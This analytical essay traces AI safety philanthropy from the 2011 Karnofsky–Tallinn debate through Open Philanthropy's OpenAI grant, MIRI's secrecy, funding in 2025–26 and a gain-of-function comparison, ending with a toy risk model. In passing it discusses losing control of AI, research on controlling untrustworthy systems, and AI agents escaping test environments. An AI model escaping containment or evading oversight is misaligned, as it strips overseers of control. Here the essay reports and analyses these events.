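In May and June 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated the value of SIAI's work by telephone and email. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to SIAI, put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei worried that the actions that people associated with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb".

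Karnofsky expected the first general AI to work like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would predict the result of every possible action, score the results and display the best plan. It would not carry out the plan, so it would need no goals of its own and have no reason to deceive anyone. He still thought it would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He thought it would be safe if the user meant well and let other people check him. A greedy or malicious user would be dangerous, but Karnofsky wrote that "they wouldn't make use of Friendliness research".

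He explained why in a later email. Someone who wanted to rule the world would immediately ask the program for superweapons. They would not let it rewrite itself beyond recognition and act on its own, so they would not need a theory of how to keep such a machine friendly, and they would not trust the theory if they had it. On this account, Friendliness research would neither help villains nor stop them.

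Tallinn conceded that somebody could use such a program to take over the world, and that by then research on Friendliness would probably not help much. But he thought the would-be ruler might easily destroy the world by accident, through a bug or an ambiguous question. The research could also prevent the situation, by making it more likely that a Friendly AI came first or that the people who built the map cared about safety.

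Tallinn also doubted that the program would remain a map, because a simple loop that fed its predictions back into actions would turn it into an agent. Groups with rival programs would also be under pressure not to leave theirs idle while people read the output. He concluded that Karnofsky's scenario had a probability below 10%, and probably below 1%, since it required the first general AI to be a map, to have no side effects, and never to be used to build another kind of AI. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

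Later developments have tended to support Tallinn's view on agents. The first popular chatbots only answered questions, but within a few years their makers were selling versions that act for the user.

Karnofsky's argument about the malicious user has a different weakness. One line of the short program he sketched turned the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. He described this as just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants, but that function is a large part of what Christiano later called alignment. A malicious user may have no use for a theory of good goals, but he needs research that makes a machine follow instructions as much as a kind user does. RLHF, which hardly anyone was thinking about in 2011, is research of this kind.

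### The verdict of 2012

GiveWell decided not to recommend SIAI. Karnofsky went further in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, writing that withholding money from the institute was probably better for its mission than donating. He didn't want to leave it with nothing, though.

Misuse played little part in Karnofsky's verdict on SIAI. He thought that even if SIAI built an AI it believed to be Friendly, and a hundred brilliant people had checked the argument, the chance of a disastrous outcome would exceed 90%. His reason was that complex plans usually fail without experiments along the way. He gave similar odds that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant. If the work had any effect on the risk of extinction, he expected it to increase the risk, because it encouraged people to build agents instead of tools. He was also unimpressed by the organisation,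 which had lost $118,803 of its $541,080 budget to theft in 2009.

Karnofsky returned to the power-hungry programmer. He argued that someone who released an agent to get ahead of his rivals would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down to add a theory of Friendliness. He thought the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Dripgrind had reached a similar conclusion the year before.

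Karnofsky suggested that donors who still wanted to reduce the risk of extinction put their money in a fund set aside for that purpose until better organisations appeared.

### Thirty million dollars and a seat on the board

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in an early review of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that weaponised AI and AI for social control seemed potentially as important as losing control of AI, and less studied. Amodei, by then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that AI running a country's military strategy might be among the most serious and least understood dangers.

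The review didn't treat this as a reason to avoid alignment research. It suggested that a philanthropist could fund technical work on making AI pursue the right goals, research on law and policy, or both.

Open Philanthropy made its best-known grant to gain influence instead. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was "on advancing the state of the art". Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the research it funded. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

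The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman objected to the grant within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he calculated that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI had really exchanged the seat for a safety funder's endorsement. In another post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that by presenting ordinary AI development as a path to safe superintelligence, OpenAI drew money and attention away from groups that worked on the real problem. Later critics added that the grant had helped to start a race.

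A defender replied on a forum page, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, that OpenAI had not depended on the grant. Sam Altman's attitude, the defender said, had been that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join in, with "no worries if not". It is plausible that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, but the reply understates how large the grant was. Open Philanthropy gave nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations.

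It is harder to say what the seat achieved. The defender acknowledged that one director's influence is difficult to establish, but said Karnofsky had made the other leaders spend time on safety. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later the directors dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. If a majority of the board couldn't keep Altman out, a single seat probably gave Open Philanthropy little power to stop anything, though it may have provided useful information.

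### MIRI stops publishing

Open Philanthropy gave less to MIRI, the renamed SIAI, than to OpenAI. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and stated its reservations openly. It made a larger grant in October 2017, which its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) puts at $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI had received. Open Philanthropy increased its support partly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's paper on logical uncertainty, a subject a LessWrong commenter had called dual use in 2011. MIRI had published the paper anyway, and there is no sign that it helped anyone build a dangerous machine.

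Publishing had never been central to Yudkowsky's plans. At a 2013 meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he said he had little hope of making a random AI project's machine safe by showing it MIRI's results when it was about to destroy the world, because the builders would have needed to work with that concern "from the ground up". Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, thought the quickest route to general AI was probably a massive jumble of machine learning, unlike a system designed for safety. If they were right, publishing safety methods would not make careless builders' machines safe, and the methods might be of little use to someone malicious who had a different kind of machine.

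In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research secret by default. It feared that progress in understanding how to build controllable minds would also help people build uncontrollable ones sooner. This was SIAI's 2011 policy on a larger scale, and it made Karnofsky's earlier complaint about feedback harder to answer, because outsiders couldn't judge work they weren't allowed to read. In 2020 Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to the institute, after a committee of advisers voted on the amount.

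The secret research didn't succeed. MIRI said at the end of 2020 that it was winding down the main projects, and in January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. The secrecy did the world no visible harm, but it probably prevented little harm either, since the systems that alarmed MIRI by 2024 came from companies using methods MIRI hadn't invented.

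### Where the money goes now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It changed its name to reflect the growing number of donors it works with, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

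Estimates for most of the other funders come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical safety, security, training people for the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly grants it recommends to wealthy donors |
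| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $64 million | Research, policy and some campaigns |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research on safety |

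These add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Longview's figure is especially rough because the bulletin doubled its first-half total.

Most of the identifiable money goes to research. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will expand what it calls rigorous alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, helped apply RLHF to GPT-2 at OpenAI. His new work may not have the same commercial uses, but anyone who regrets RLHF would want to ask how he intends to tell whether it will.

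Coefficient's announcement sets no test for the speed-up effect. It says the organisation turns down many good proposals, and it describes bigger compute budgets, shorter investigations and fewer approvals. A typical grant now needs the active consent of only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Such speed makes sense if powerful AI is a few years away, but it also leaves less time to ask who else might use the results.

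A 2023 US National Science Foundation grant programme for safe AI systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance. This rule addresses a problem that Ren and colleagues found in common safety tests, where a higher score may only mean that a model is more capable. But it wouldn't have excluded RLHF, whose developers were trying to make models do what people wanted, and it doesn't cover misuse.

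Jaan Tallinn has moved further towards restriction. He is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where invited evaluators recommend grants. His stated priorities include certifying data centres, speed limits, liability laws, off-switches and committees with a veto, along with constructive uses of AI. About $29 million of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

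Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants for both research and political work. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and promotes regulation, was to get $1.64 million. MIRI was to get $1.61 million, though most of that depended on matching gifts from others. These two groups, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode and the Secure AI Project together account for about $4.9 million, or a seventh of the round. Of the five, only MIRI is known chiefly for wanting superintelligence banned. ControlAI and PauseAI don't appear on the list.

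Nearly all of MIRI's money came from evaluators on the fund's "freedom" track, which is meant to find ways to avoid concentrations of authority. This is surprising because MIRI's draft treaty would give two governments authority over the world's AI chips. The choice makes sense if the evaluators thought a company with an obedient superintelligence was the greater threat to freedom.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round. A sister company is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect one another's security before deployment, under independent supervision. Tallinn will pay at least $5 million of it. The inspections would look for leaks and for AI agents that can escape their test environments, as OpenAI's did in July. A prize like this supports research, company restraint and the verification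 of a future treaty, and it seems unlikely to teach criminals anything useful.

Campaigns for an outright ban still receive much less money than research. Resolution's grant is about a hundred times what the fund recommended for MIRI. The Future of Life Institute pays for its own advertising, but the published figures for 2025 and 2026 don't suggest that campaigners as a whole receive nearly as much as researchers. Even Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which typically offers $200,000 to $2 million a year, is for work such as policy research, legal work and training.

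American tax law partly explains this, because it heavily penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying and limits how much lobbying ordinary charities may do. A small campaign also can't spend $160 million in a year, whereas a laboratory can by buying compute. Some funders also have a financial reason to hesitate. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, and a ban that worked would destroy much of it.

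Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that AI would have come nearly as fast without his money, but he accepts that criticism of this policy is fair if one should choose a policy for everyone who reasons the same way, as some decision theorists recommend. If all worried investors abstained, the effect might be large even though each one's abstention changes little.

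### When a government stopped paying

The US government had to make a similar judgment about research on viruses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. A small part of this research makes germs more contagious or deadly so that scientists can recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare for them. What the scientists learn might also help an attacker, and the altered germ might escape.

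In October 2014, after a summer of accidents with anthrax and smallpox samples at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Officials asked researchers who already had grants or private money to pause voluntarily.

The pause didn't cover tests of natural strains unless the tests were expected to make the strains more dangerous, and agencies could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects. Over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let ten continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. In 2016, after raising the question itself, NIH also decided that a project on bat coronaviruses with partners in Wuhan fell outside the pause. People still argue about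 whether that decision was right.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a government panel that would weigh the risks and benefits of the most worrying proposals before NIH funded them. The panel reviewed only a handful in its first years and approved two of the best-known influenza projects. The pause led to a long study of the risks and a standing review process, and it delayed some experiments by three years. Nobody can show that it prevented an outbreak, and it didn't apply to laboratories that had other funding.

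President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order that ended federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States until the White House had written a new policy. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, not only three kinds of virus. Agencies could still make exceptions but had to report them to the White House. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

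By that July NIH had flagged more than 40 projects, some of them on tuberculosis, a disease that kills over a million people a year. The White House missed its early September deadline for the new policy, so researchers had stopped work under a broad definition before anyone had written the detailed rules. An indefinite pause of this kind does more harm than the first one did if it stops work on treatments, and it is too early to say whether it has made anyone safer.

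AI donors could copy the better part of the 2014 rule, which applied to experiments based on what they would probably produce, and not to the whole subject. A funder might refuse projects it expects to improve general capability but still pay for tests and monitoring. But NIH had leverage because virologists depended on its grants. OpenAI and Anthropic don't depend on Coefficient Giving, so a donor's refusal would mainly restrain the academics and non-profits that are least likely to build a superintelligence.

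### A calculation for a donor

A small model shows how much the choice between research and a campaign depends on the possible side effects:

Risk = b × [m + (1 − m) × u × w]

Here b is the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and m is the chance that it is misaligned, so that people lose control. The chance that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence misuses it catastrophically is u. The weight w is 1 if misuse is as bad as loss of control, and greater than 1 if misuse is worse.

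All the numbers that follow are invented. Take b = 0.8, m = 0.3, u = 0.1 and w = 1:

Risk = 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.296

Suppose a research grant cuts m from 0.30 to 0.29. The total risk falls by 0.0072, to 0.8 × (0.29 + 0.71 × 0.1) = 0.2888. The grant reduces the risk of losing control by 0.0080 but adds 0.0008 to the risk of misuse, because misusers take over one in ten of the machines it makes controllable. With these numbers, this part of the dual-use problem cancels a tenth of the benefit.

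| What the donor's money does | Risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2960 | |
| Research cuts m to 0.29 | 0.2888 | −0.0072 |
| The same research also raises b to 0.82 | 0.2960 | None |
| The same research also raises u to about 0.113 | 0.2960 | None |
| A campaign cuts b to 0.78 | 0.2886 | −0.0074 |
| The same campaign also raises m to 0.31 | 0.2956 | −0.0004 |
| Research and campaign, without side effects | 0.2816 | −0.0144 |

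The benefit of Friendly AI research disappears if the work makes superintelligence about two percentage points more likely, perhaps by reassuring builders who would otherwise have held back. It also disappears if the work makes misuse of an aligned system about 1.3 points more likely. A donor could not measure changes that small.

The campaign could also lose almost all of its gain if a ban drove the work to secret projects with less time for safety and this raised m by only one point. And if the campaign is nearly hopeless and lowers b by only 0.001, it saves 0.00037, about a twentieth of what the research saves.

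The benefit of research also vanishes if w reaches 10, since turning a misaligned machine into an aligned one then replaces a certain disaster with a one in ten chance of something ten times as bad. In general this happens when u × w = 1. Few people think that rule by a tyrant would be ten times as bad as extinction. But the threshold falls to w = 2 for someone who expects half of all owners to abuse a superintelligence, and to w = 1 for someone who is sure that every owner would. For donors with these views, the risk of misuse cancels the benefit of alignment research, but a campaign still helps because it reduces both dangers together.

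The model leaves out the cost of each change. A donor who could cut m by one point for $10 million, or b by two points for $100 million, should start with the research. In 2024 one small donor published a fuller comparison and estimated that policy work did about three times as much good per dollar as technical research. The ratio reversed if the chance of solving alignment without government help was close to even. A smooth formula like this one doesn't capture that extra money matters most when the total is near what success requires, just as a vote matters most in a close election.

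The formula also leaves out time. A project that brings superintelligence forward by a month may not change b, but alignment researchers lose a month. A pause that only delays superintelligence also leaves b unchanged, but it can lower m if researchers use the delay well. The formula omits the cures and wealth that a safe superintelligence might bring, so a ban always appears to have no downside. It also counts only misuse of a superintelligence, not crimes like the firewall break-ins of early 2026, which a ban on superintelligence wouldn't have stopped.
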